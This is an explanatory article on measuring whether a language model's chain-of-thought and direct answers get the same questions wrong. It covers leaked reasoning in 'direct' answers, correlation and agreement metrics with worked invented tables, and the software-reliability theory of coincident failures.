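# Error correlation between chain-of-thought and direct answers from the same language model

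## Two ways of getting an answer from one model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can answer a question immediately or write out some reasoning first. The written reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT). An answer that follows a chain of thought is a reasoned answer, and an answer without one is a direct answer. Reasoned answers tend to be right more often, mostly on mathematics and logic. But accuracy rates alone don't show whether the two kinds of answer are wrong on the same questions, which matters to anyone who hopes to use one to check the other.

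Suppose a model answers ten questions twice, once with reasoning and once without, and gets seven right each time. If both sets of answers miss the same three questions, choosing between them can't raise the score. If the direct answers miss questions 1, 2 and 3 while the reasoned answers miss 4, 5 and 6, every question has at least one right answer, and always choosing it would give a score of ten. Accuracy is 70% for each mode in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires checking which mode was right on each question.

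### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it processes all the text so far, including what it has already written, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats.

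The two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low *T* concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and greedy decoding is the limit as *T* goes to zero. Because sampling is random, a model can give different answers to the same question in the same mode, and any comparison between modes has to allow for that.

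A language model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a one-token direct answer must come from a single pass, however hard the question is. When the model writes a chain of thought, each token it generates becomes input to later passes, so later steps can build on the results of earlier ones. The chain therefore adds serial computation and provides text that the model can use to produce the final answer.

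Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved example that showed only the answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. They also tested which part of this method improved the answers. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was about the same as with no reasoning. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer.

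The first result is evidence against the idea that any extra computation is enough. It is consistent with the serial account, since a dot carries no intermediate result back into the network. The second result suggests that the answer depends on the text before it. Both tests used models from 2022 that had not been trained to reason before answering, so the results may not apply to current models.

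The two modes otherwise share everything, including the weights (the numbers set by training), the training data and the question. If the model learned a false fact in training, both modes have it. A chain of thought can also go wrong in its own ways, because a mistake in one line becomes input to the next. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer and found that 46% were almost correct, with only minor mistakes such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step, while 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. The direct answer is presumably more likely to share the major errors than the minor ones.

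### Prompts, thinking modes and switches

The method in that paper is prompted CoT, in which the user shows the model worked examples or adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Many newer models don't need this prompting because they have a built-in thinking mode, meaning that their developers trained them to reason before replying, usually in a separate block. Users may not be able to read that block. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, customers can see at most a summary of the reasoning, and many models show none of it by default.

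Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, define hybrid thinking as one model with an extended reasoning mode and a concise direct-answer mode. The user selects the mode by adding a control token to the question. Hybrid models often still reason in direct-answer mode, which limits their use for comparing errors, even though one can switch modes while holding everything else fixed.

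The same group had shown this a year earlier in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen3-8B, a small hybrid model whose weights anyone can download, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With thinking off, its replies still averaged 958 tokens and used words like "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in total. On harder competition problems, the average was 4,062 tokens. Another language model read the no-think replies of three Qwen3 sizes on three benchmarks and found reasoning in 92–100% of them. The paper's sample prompt asks the model to reason step by step, so these results test the thinking switch and tell us little about what happens when a user asks for only the answer. The paper's "pure no-think" comparison model also averaged 703 tokens on MATH-500, far more than it takes to state a final number.

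Training seems to cause hybrid models to keep reasoning when thinking is turned off. Wang and colleagues trained one base model in three ways on equal amounts of data. The version trained only on no-think examples averaged 430 tokens on MATH-500 and got 53% right. With thinking off, the hybrid version averaged 2,971 tokens and got 77% right, much closer to the 87% scored by the version trained only to think. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to both modes sharing the same feed-forward weights, which make up a large part of each layer. Giving each mode its own copy of these weights in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut words like "wait" in no-think replies to hard competition problems from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer, but the replies were still about 4,100 tokens long.

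In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off in six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested them with and without an instruction to give only the answer. A language model, which agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time, judged whether the text around each answer contained at least one step of inference. Without the instruction, such a step appeared in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of replies to open-ended mathematics. Adding "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" reduced these to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. The instruction therefore works quite well when the model only has to pick an option, but poorly when it has to construct the answer.

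Harder questions could explain some of that, so Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in different formats for one model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched off. It reasoned in 87% of replies to the multiple-choice version and 37% of replies to the yes/no version. A researcher who wants direct answers without reasoning is better off with closed formats.

### Requested and forced answers

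All of the direct answers so far are requested. Someone asks for the answer alone or switches off reasoning, but the model may write reasoning anyway. The alternative is a forced direct answer, where the evaluator writes the opening of the reply, such as "The answer is", lets the model continue, and cuts it off after a few words.

The fullest comparison of the two is by Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They looked at 20 published comparisons of CoT with direct answering and found that in 16 of them nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answers. They then measured how much this matters, mainly on 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from five families. They repeated the experiment on six larger models (up to 675 billion parameters) and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship,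 with its reasoning mode off.

Each model answered every question in three ways: with CoT, with a request for the final answer and no working, and with a forced answer of at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Every condition ran under 24 versions of the prompt, with greedy decoding. (Rerunning five of the models at temperature 0.7 moved the pooled results by less than a point.)

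They counted a requested answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, because a forced answer could not be longer than that. A language model then judged which answers in a sample contained a step towards the solution. They also compared every pair of models to see which gained more from CoT, and checked whether the result changed when the direct answers were forced.

| Benchmark | Requested answers that ran long | Long answers that contained reasoning | Model pairs whose order flipped |
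|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | 20% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% | 21% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% | 18% |

Short answers almost never contained reasoning (1% at most). Multiplying the first two columns shows that somewhat more than a quarter of the requested direct answers in mathematics were not really direct, and about one in seven on BIG-Bench Hard. Models varied widely around these averages. On GSM8K, some never gave long answers and some always did. Among the larger models, size was a poor predictor of how often answers were long. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model gave long answers to 41% of GSM8K questions, and the largest Mistral model to practically none.

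The wording of the prompt also affects answer length. With no instruction about working, every model gave long answers to practically every GSM8K question. Under the strictest wording, which forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all the wordings tested.

The effect can be large. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen4-Max for the answer alone on MATH-500, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions. CoT added only 2.7 points of accuracy over those requested answers, but 16.0 points over forced answers. The first gain is small because the model was reasoning in both conditions, so it isn't evidence that the model hardly needs to reason on competition mathematics.

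The two numbers are related algebraically. Let *C* be accuracy with CoT, *F* accuracy with forced answers, and *w* the share of requested answers that run long. If long requested answers are as accurate as reasoned ones and short ones are as accurate as forced ones, requested accuracy is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and the gain from CoT over requested answers is (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*). For Qwen4-Max, this gives a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7.

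The assumption is less accurate for the panel. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long requested answers, accuracy was 38.0% for requested answers, 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for reasoned answers. The correction failed completely on HotpotQA, a fourth benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, where CoT adds little and a long answer is often just a long name.

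### What this does to a comparison of errors

Ariel and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often the two kinds of answer fail on the same item, so what follows is an inference, though a fairly safe one. When the model reasons in its "direct" answer, the comparison is between two reasoned answers, which will probably fail together more often than a reasoned and a truly direct answer would. This makes the two modes look more alike than they are. On Qwen4-Max, CoT gains 16.0 points over forced answers, so the reasoned answer must be right and the forced one wrong on at least 16 of every 100 questions. For requested answers, the same calculation gives a minimum of fewer than three.

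The leak is also worst on hard questions, where it does the most damage. Ariel and colleagues scored each question's difficulty by how often the other models' forced answers to it were wrong. On both mathematics benchmarks, each ten-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long requested answer by 1.11. Most errors occur on hard questions, so the leak affects the questions that matter most for measuring whether errors coincide. Discarding the long answers doesn't fix this, because it leaves an easier set of questions.

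Forced answers have their own problem, which may have the opposite effect. Writing the start of a model's reply can disrupt its answer, and cutting the reply short can leave an answer that the scoring software cannot read. One 8-billion-parameter Mistral model got 17.8% of its forced BIG-Bench Hard answers right under strict scoring and 48.5% when the scorer accepted right answers in the wrong format. Under strict scoring, all those formatting failures would look like questions that the model got wrong when answering directly but right when reasoning. Forcing can also improve accuracy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which hardly ever wrote out its working when asked for only the answer, scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones.

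Stopping the reply after the answer matters as much as supplying its opening. When Lei and colleagues began the reply for four models but let them continue writing, some reasoned after the answer or inside the box meant to hold it. On open-ended questions, the accuracy of the first answer fell to 33%, from 84% when the models wrote the whole reply with the thinking switch off. Much of that drop presumably comes from losing the reasoning they had done in those replies, but some could come from the disruption.

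### Models that always reason

Users can largely no longer choose between chain-of-thought and direct answers on several of the strongest models. According to Anthropic, users cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5, although they still can on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, under most settings. Claude models from version 4.6 on also reject a reply that the user has started, which rules out forced answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept a reasoning setting of "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. Google Cloud states that users cannot turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro either.

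When a model's reasoning can be hidden from the user, a one-word reply doesn't show that the model answered directly. Anthropic also notes that Claude may skip thinking on simple requests, so some answers recorded as "reasoned" have no reasoning behind them. Repeated sampling is harder too, because the newest Claude models run only at the default temperature, and OpenAI's have no temperature setting while reasoning is on. Small open-weight models have none of these restrictions, and they provide most of the item-level evidence on whether the two modes get the same questions wrong.

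## How to measure whether errors coincide

Anyone who can run a model in both modes on the same items can sort those items into four groups, according to which of the two answers was right. The shares of items in the groups, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, make up the joint outcome table. Here is an invented case with 1,000 items:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer right | 600 (*a*) | 250 (*b*) | 850 |
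| Reasoned answer wrong | 50 (*c*) | 100 (*d*) | 150 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The totals give the accuracy of each mode, 85% and 65%. If we know only those two figures, the number of items that both modes get wrong could be anything from 0 to 150.

If the errors were independent, a direct answer would be wrong 35% of the time whether or not the reasoned answer was right. Both answers would then be wrong on 52.5 items, which is 35% of the 150 that the reasoned answer missed. In the table, both are wrong on 100 items, nearly twice as many.

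Conditional failure rates express the same fact more usefully. When the reasoned answer is wrong, the direct answer is also wrong 67% of the time (100 out of 150), compared with 35% overall. This rate matters if direct answers are used to catch mistakes in reasoning. If reasoning is used to correct wrong direct answers, the relevant rate is how often the reasoned answer is wrong too, which is 29% (100 out of 350), compared with 15% overall.

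Testing whether one mode is more accurate doesn't measure whether their errors coincide. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, to compare thinking and non-thinking modes on character-level tasks such as spotting palindromes. The test uses only *b* and *c*, the counts of items that just one mode gets right. If those counts are 250 and 50, the result is the same whether the modes share 100 failures or none.

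### The correlation coefficient and its ceiling

Write 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and each mode becomes a column of ones and zeros. The error correlation φ is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns. With *r* = *c* + *d* for the reasoned error rate and *s* = *b* + *d* for the direct one, the formula is

φ = (*d* − *rs*) / √(*r*(1 − *r*) *s*(1 − *s*))

The numerator of φ is the observed share of joint failures minus the share that independence predicts, here 0.1000 − 0.0525 = 0.0475. The denominator is about 0.170, so φ is about 0.28. φ is zero when errors are independent and negative when the two modes fail together less often than independence predicts.

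Most people would call a correlation of 0.28 weak. But φ can't reach 1 here, because that would require both modes to miss exactly the same items, and one misses 150 while the other misses 350. The most they can overlap is for all 150 reasoned errors to fall among the 350 direct ones. Setting *d* = *r* in the formula gives the ceiling when *r* is the smaller rate:

φ_max = √(*r*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *r*)))

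That is about 0.57 in the invented case, so the observed φ is 49% of the highest value it could have.

The maximum possible φ falls quickly as the two error rates move apart. Suppose reasoning cuts a model's error rate from 40% to 2%, and the direct answer also misses every item in that 2%. The direct answer is then never right when the reasoned answer is wrong, yet φ is only 0.17. It would be a mistake to read that value as near independence, because the errors overlap as much as the two error rates allow. This problem matters in practice because large accuracy gaps between CoT and direct answers are common, especially in mathematics.

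One remedy is to divide φ by its ceiling, which gives Loevinger's *H*. This equals 1 whenever the less accurate mode also fails every question that the more accurate mode fails. Another remedy is to use the odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, which is 4.8 here and would be 1 under independence. *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* (Warrens, 2008) lists rescaled versions of the odds ratio, such as Yule's *Q*, among the few measures that can range from −1 to 1 whatever the two error rates are. However, the odds ratio becomes infinite when *b* or *c* is zero, and *c* is often small.

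### Cohen's kappa

Kappa starts from agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures, and they applied Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, to right-or-wrong outcomes. They called the result error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

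Two answers "agree" here if both are right or both are wrong. They agree on 70% of the invented items. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be (0.85 × 0.65) + (0.15 × 0.35) = 60.5%, so κ is (0.70 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605), or about 0.24.

Kappa equals φ when the two modes are equally accurate. Otherwise it is closer to zero, because it counts the gap in accuracy as disagreement. Researchers differ on whether this is desirable. Geirhos and colleagues left out correlation because they considered it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. Kohli (2026) chose φ in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study of language models that vote on the same items, and objected that kappa mixes up how common errors are with how dependent they are.

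If the aim is to find out whether two systems behave alike, a gap in accuracy is a real difference and should count. Someone comparing modes usually knows about the gap already and wants to know what else differs, which favours φ. Reporting the coefficient's maximum matters more than which coefficient is chosen, because Warrens proved that φ and kappa give the same number (0.49 here) when each is divided by its own maximum.

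*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of outcomes that one answerer copies from the other, when both are equally accurate. Suppose one answerer copies the other's outcome with probability *p*, and otherwise is right or wrong at random with the same accuracy. If both have error rate *r*, they fail together at a rate of *r*(*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*). Subtracting *r*², the rate expected by chance, leaves *p* × *r*(1 − *r*), and dividing by *r*(1 − *r*) gives a kappa of *p*. When accuracies differ, kappa also includes a factor for the mismatch, and if one answerer is never wrong, kappa is zero whatever the other does. Kappa therefore still depends partly on accuracy, even though it corrects for chance agreement.

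### Wrong together and wrong in the same way

φ and kappa treat all wrong answers as alike. That does no harm on yes/no items, which have only one wrong answer. On a four-option item, both modes may choose B when the answer is A, or one may choose B and the other C. In the second case anyone comparing the answers can see that something is wrong. In the first, the two answers seem to confirm each other.

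Suppose that the invented items have four options and that the two modes chose the same wrong option on 60 of the 100 joint failures. Their rate of agreement when both err is then 60%, compared with 33% if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare different models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They preferred it to overall agreement because two accurate models often agree just by being right. The random baseline depends on the number of options, and it was 12.7% on a second set of questions in the same study, most of which had ten options.

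These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a well-written test. An excess over 33% may come from one attractive wrong option and doesn't necessarily mean that the two answers were wrong for the same reason. The measure also doesn't show how often both modes fail. Sixty matches in 100 joint failures and three in five both give 60%, so *d* has to be reported with it.

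On open-ended questions, two answers can both be wrong much more often than they are both wrong with the same answer. In *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. The model got 47.5% right with thinking and 22.9% without, so both answers must have been wrong at least 29.6% of the time. Yet they report an error rate of 1.25% for the pair, which is possible only if it excludes cases where the two wrong answers differed.

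*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). CAPA has the same form as kappa, but agreement means choosing the same option, and it can use the probability that a model gives to each option.

- Observed agreement: for each item, multiply the probabilities that the two answerers give to each option, add the products up, and average over all items.
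- Chance agreement: *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂)*m*, where *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the two answerers give to the right option, and *m* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1).
- CAPA is observed minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement.

If only the final answers are available, CAPA gives each chosen option probability 1. In the invented case, the two modes then choose the same option on 660 of the 1,000 items (600 that both get right and 60 that both get wrong), so observed agreement is 0.66. Chance agreement is 0.5525 + 0.0525/3 = 0.57, so CAPA is 0.09/0.43, or 0.21. It would be 0.30 if the wrong answers had matched on all 100 joint failures, and 0.07 if they had matched on none. Kappa would be 0.24 in all three cases. With only two options, this version of CAPA is the same as error consistency. For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues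 drop the second term of chance agreement, because two unrelated wrong answers almost never match.

Goel and colleagues give an example in which two models prefer the same option on both of two items. Error consistency is 1.00, but CAPA, which uses the models' probabilities, is only 0.21 because neither model is fully confident. With chain-of-thought answers, a model's probabilities for the options also depend on the chain it has written, and another chain might have led to a different answer. A fair estimate would require sampling many chains and counting the final answers.

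### Oracle accuracy

A chooser that picked the right answer whenever either mode had it would have an accuracy of 1 − *d*, or 90%, the highest possible for any method that only chooses between the two answers. This is exactly *c*, or five points, higher than the accuracy of always using the reasoned answer. The 250 items that only the reasoned answer got right don't add to this gain, because always using the reasoned answer already gets them right.

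Some of that five-point gain in oracle accuracy may be luck. Random guessing among four options would correctly answer an average of 37.5 of the 150 questions that chain-of-thought got wrong, and direct answering got 50 of them right. High oracle accuracy on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that the second mode can reliably answer questions the first can't.

The table below shows where the invented case falls between independent errors and the greatest overlap that the two error rates allow.

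| Measure | Independent errors | Invented case | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer wrong when reasoned answer is wrong | 35% | 67% | 100% |
| φ | 0 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| CAPA (four options, final answers only) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Oracle accuracy | 94.8% | 90% | 85% |

### Comparing each mode with itself

Sampling is random, so two chain-of-thought answers to the same item can differ. Comparing one chain-of-thought answer with one direct answer therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from switching between the two modes. A study also needs the error correlation within each mode as a baseline, measured from two sampled answers per item in each mode. Greedy decoding can't provide this baseline because it should repeat the same answer and give a correlation of 1.

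A second set of answers can correct more errors than another set even if its own errors are more correlated with the first set's. Suppose someone samples the reasoned answers again, and the new batch is also 85% right and shares 90 failures with the old one. The within-mode φ is 0.53, nearly double the cross-mode 0.28. But the new batch is right on 60 of the old one's 150 errors, while the direct answers are right on only 50, because the new batch is more accurate overall. The maximum possible φ also differs, at 1 for two equally accurate samples and 0.57 across modes. Klein and colleagues point out the same imbalance in vision research, where two people tend to be closer in accuracy than a person and a model, so the kappa between two people is likely to be higher from the start.

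At least two studies include such a baseline. Wu and colleagues paired a thinking answer with both a second thinking answer and a no-thinking one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written under the same prompt with programs written under different prompts, one of which encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

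A within-mode baseline can also reveal that switching modes did very little. For one model in *SyntaxBench*, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the "non-thinking" setting turned off only the accounting of the reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Larni and colleagues disclose this and report that setting separately. If a study missed such a problem, a cross-mode correlation close to the within-mode one would be the warning sign.

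### Reporting each dataset separately

Pooling easy and hard items can produce a correlation between chain-of-thought and direct-answer errors even when the errors are independent at each difficulty level. Suppose each mode is wrong on 10% of 500 easy items and 60% of 500 hard ones, with independent errors within each set. Both modes fail together on 5 easy items and 180 hard ones, for a total of 185. In the pooled data, each mode has an error rate of 35%, so independence predicts only 122.5 joint failures. The correlation between their errors, φ, is therefore 0.27 in the pooled data, although it is zero within each set.

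Pooling datasets can also lower the correlation. Suppose reasoned and direct answers have error rates of 5% and 55% on one dataset, and 25% and 15% on another of equal size. If the errors are independent within each dataset, the pooled φ is −0.12. A mix of mathematics problems and tasks on which reasoning increases errors could produce this pattern. The pooled value is still correct for someone whose questions come in exactly that mix, so it is worth reporting alongside the value for each dataset.

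Items within a dataset also differ in difficulty, which has the same effect on a smaller scale. For this reason, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. Kohli grouped items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. This removes any correlation between models except that due to the grouping, and the average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

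### Confidence intervals

With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for φ in the invented example runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.34. With 100 items in the same proportions, it runs from about 0.08 to 0.48, or from near-independence to most of the maximum possible value. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that intervals for kappa still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials. The intervals were especially wide when accuracy was nearly perfect, and small samples gave estimates that were too low.

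The usual way to get an interval for φ is the bootstrap. The researcher draws 1,000 items from the original 1,000 with replacement, keeping the two answers to each item together, recalculates φ, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the interval. If there are several samples per item, the researcher should still draw whole items, because answers to the same question are not independent. Textbook formulas are riskier. For example, Geirhos and colleagues warn against putting a standard binomial interval around the observed agreement, because the expected agreement is also estimated from the same data.

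Confidence intervals matter most on small benchmarks. On AIME24, Wu and colleagues report error rates of 1.67% for pairs of thinking answers and 1.25% for pairs with one thinking and one no-thinking answer. If these rates come from eight pairs per problem, as seems likely from the percentages, the difference is four cases versus three.

A significance score does not replace an interval. It measures how sure one can be that some dependence exists, and it grows with the size of the test even when the overlap stays the same. Nogueira and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations the number of joint failures lies above the number expected under independence. This score equals φ multiplied by √(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. It is 8.8 for the invented table, but the same proportions in 100 items give 2.8.

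### Separating formatting failures from wrong answers

Scoring software marks unreadable answers wrong, and the two modes tend to produce them at different rates. In *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming tasks, turning on thinking in Doubao-1.6 raised the rate of syntax errors from 4.4% to 9.4% and of truncated output from 1.2% to 1.9%. A syntax error is a real defect in a program, but most people who ask whether two lines of thought went wrong together have a different kind of mistake in mind.

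Scoring errors can bias φ in either direction. Suppose that on 80 of the 250 items where only the reasoned answer was marked right, the direct answer was also right but in a format the scorer couldn't read. Moving these items to "both right" raises φ from 0.28 to 0.38, so the formatting failures had made the modes look more independent than they were. Suppose instead that on 40 of the 100 joint failures both answers were right but the scorer rejected them, perhaps because the answer key was wrong. Correcting those items lowers φ from 0.28 to 0.18.

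Larni and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong but report their rate separately, which shows how large the problem could be. Kohli gave unreadable votes a random label. This was harmless because they made up less than 0.1% of the total, but at higher rates random labels would add noise and tend to pull φ towards zero. Dropping the affected items could leave an easier test, just as discarding long requested answers would. Nogueira and colleagues discarded 40.8% of their programs for failing basic tests, then repeated the analysis under several other rules and found that the main conclusions held. A comparison of modes can be checked similarly by building the joint outcome table twice, once under strict scoring and once with a scorer that accepts any recognisable answer, and seeing whether φ changes.

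## Why separate attempts still fail together

Two answers can have correlated errors even if neither influenced the other. Software engineers worked out why in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. If each version failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that this calculation is almost always too optimistic, even if the teams never speak to each other. Their argument also applies to a language model that answers the same question twice.

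### Two attempts in the same mode

Some items are harder than others, and the difficulty function θ(x) measures this as the probability that a given mode fails on item x when sampled again. If a model gets a question wrong in about 30 of every 100 sampled chains of thought, θ is about 0.3 for reasoned answers to that question. In Eckhardt and Lee's version, many different programmers might take on the job, and θ(x) was the share of them whose programs would fail on input x.

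Now sample two answers separately in the same mode. On any one item, the second draw doesn't depend on the first, so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all items, this is E[θ²]. The mode's error rate is μ = E[θ], and the variance of θ is E[θ²] − μ² by definition, so

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

If errors were independent, two attempts would both fail at a rate of μ², where μ is the mean error rate. The excess over μ² is the variance in difficulty across items, which can't be negative and is zero only if every item is equally hard.

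Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is picked at random and both coins are tossed under it, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability ½(0.16) + ½(0.36) = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. A tail on the first coin is weak evidence that the 60% condition applies, so it makes a tail on the second more likely, even though the coins don't affect each other. In the same way, a wrong answer is evidence that the item is hard, which raises the probability that a second attempt will fail from μ to μ + Var(θ)/μ, where θ is an item's failure probability and μ is the mean of θ across items.

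The within-mode error correlation follows directly, because both answers have the same error rate:

φ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ))

This explains the pooled example in the previous section, where errors that were independent within the easy and hard sets had a φ of 0.27 overall. It also explains why greedy decoding gives a within-mode correlation of 1. A mode that always repeats its answer has a θ of 0 or 1 on every item, so Var(θ) equals μ(1 − μ).

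Errors can be rare and still be correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an imaginary system in which every version handles the same 99% of inputs correctly. A randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a randomly chosen pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if failures were independent. The pair is still better than a single version, but when one version fails, the other also fails almost two-thirds of the time.

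The best-known empirical test came in 1986, from Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They had instructions not to discuss it with each other. Every version had to pass 200 random tests, and 23 of the 27 then got more than 99.9% of a further million right. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of those tests. Their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. (With coding agents in place of the students, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 against an expected 115.)

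Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two programmers forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That error made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, and the first version failed whenever the second did. So versions that share a misunderstanding don't always fail on exactly the same inputs.

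Littlewood and colleagues report that systems that took a majority vote among three of the versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### One attempt in each mode

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, which could mean different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. For a language model, let θ_A be the difficulty function for direct answers and θ_B the one for reasoned answers. If the two answers are sampled separately, both are wrong on item x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over items gives

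P(both wrong) = E[θ_A θ_B] = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if items that are hard in one mode tend to be hard in the other, and negative if they tend to be easy in the other. When it is negative, the two answers fail together less often than independent ones would. This can't happen with two answers from the same mode, because their covariance is a variance, which is never negative.

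Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could count on a negative covariance. They cite calculations by Littlewood and Miller that gave a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call "rather a contrived one". Reasoned and direct answers may differ more than two programs written to the same specification, since a chain of thought changes which computations the model can do. But this gives no reason to expect a particular sign, so the covariance should be measured.

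The same algebra connects the cross-mode correlation to the two within-mode correlations:

φ_AB = corr(θ_A, θ_B) × √(φ_AA φ_BB)

Here φ_AA and φ_BB are the within-mode correlations, and corr(θ_A, θ_B) measures how similar item difficulty is across the two modes. A cross-mode φ can be low because different items are hard for each mode, or because each mode is so erratic that its own repeated attempts barely correlate. Dividing φ_AB by √(φ_AA φ_BB) separates these two causes by recovering corr(θ_A, θ_B). This is the main use of the within-mode baselines from the previous section.

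### An example with four kinds of item

The following error rates are invented. A quarter of the items need several steps of working. Direct answers usually get these wrong, while chains of thought usually get them right. A tenth of the items depend on a fact the model never learned. On a twentieth, reasoning tends to change a correct first answer to a wrong one. The last two columns show the share of all items on which both answers are wrong.

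| Kind of item | Share of items | Direct answer wrong | Reasoned answer wrong | Both wrong: one of each mode | Both wrong: two reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 5% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Multi-step | 25% | 90% | 10% | 2.25% | 0.25% |
| Missing fact | 10% | 90% | 85% | 7.65% | 7.23% |
| Harmed by reasoning | 5% | 20% | 70% | 0.70% | 2.45% |
| All items | 100% | 35.5% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 9.9% |

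The cross-mode φ is about 0.29, compared with about 0.57 for two reasoned answers and about 0.70 for two direct answers. By the formula above, the correlation between the two difficulty functions is 0.29/√(0.57 × 0.70), or about 0.46, so an item's difficulty in one mode only moderately predicts its difficulty in the other.

Most of the cross-mode correlation comes from items that require facts the model doesn't know. Without those items, φ would fall from 0.29 to 0.08. On the multi-step and harmed items alone, it would be about −0.35, because the model tends to do better with chain-of-thought on the multi-step items and with direct answers on the harmed ones.

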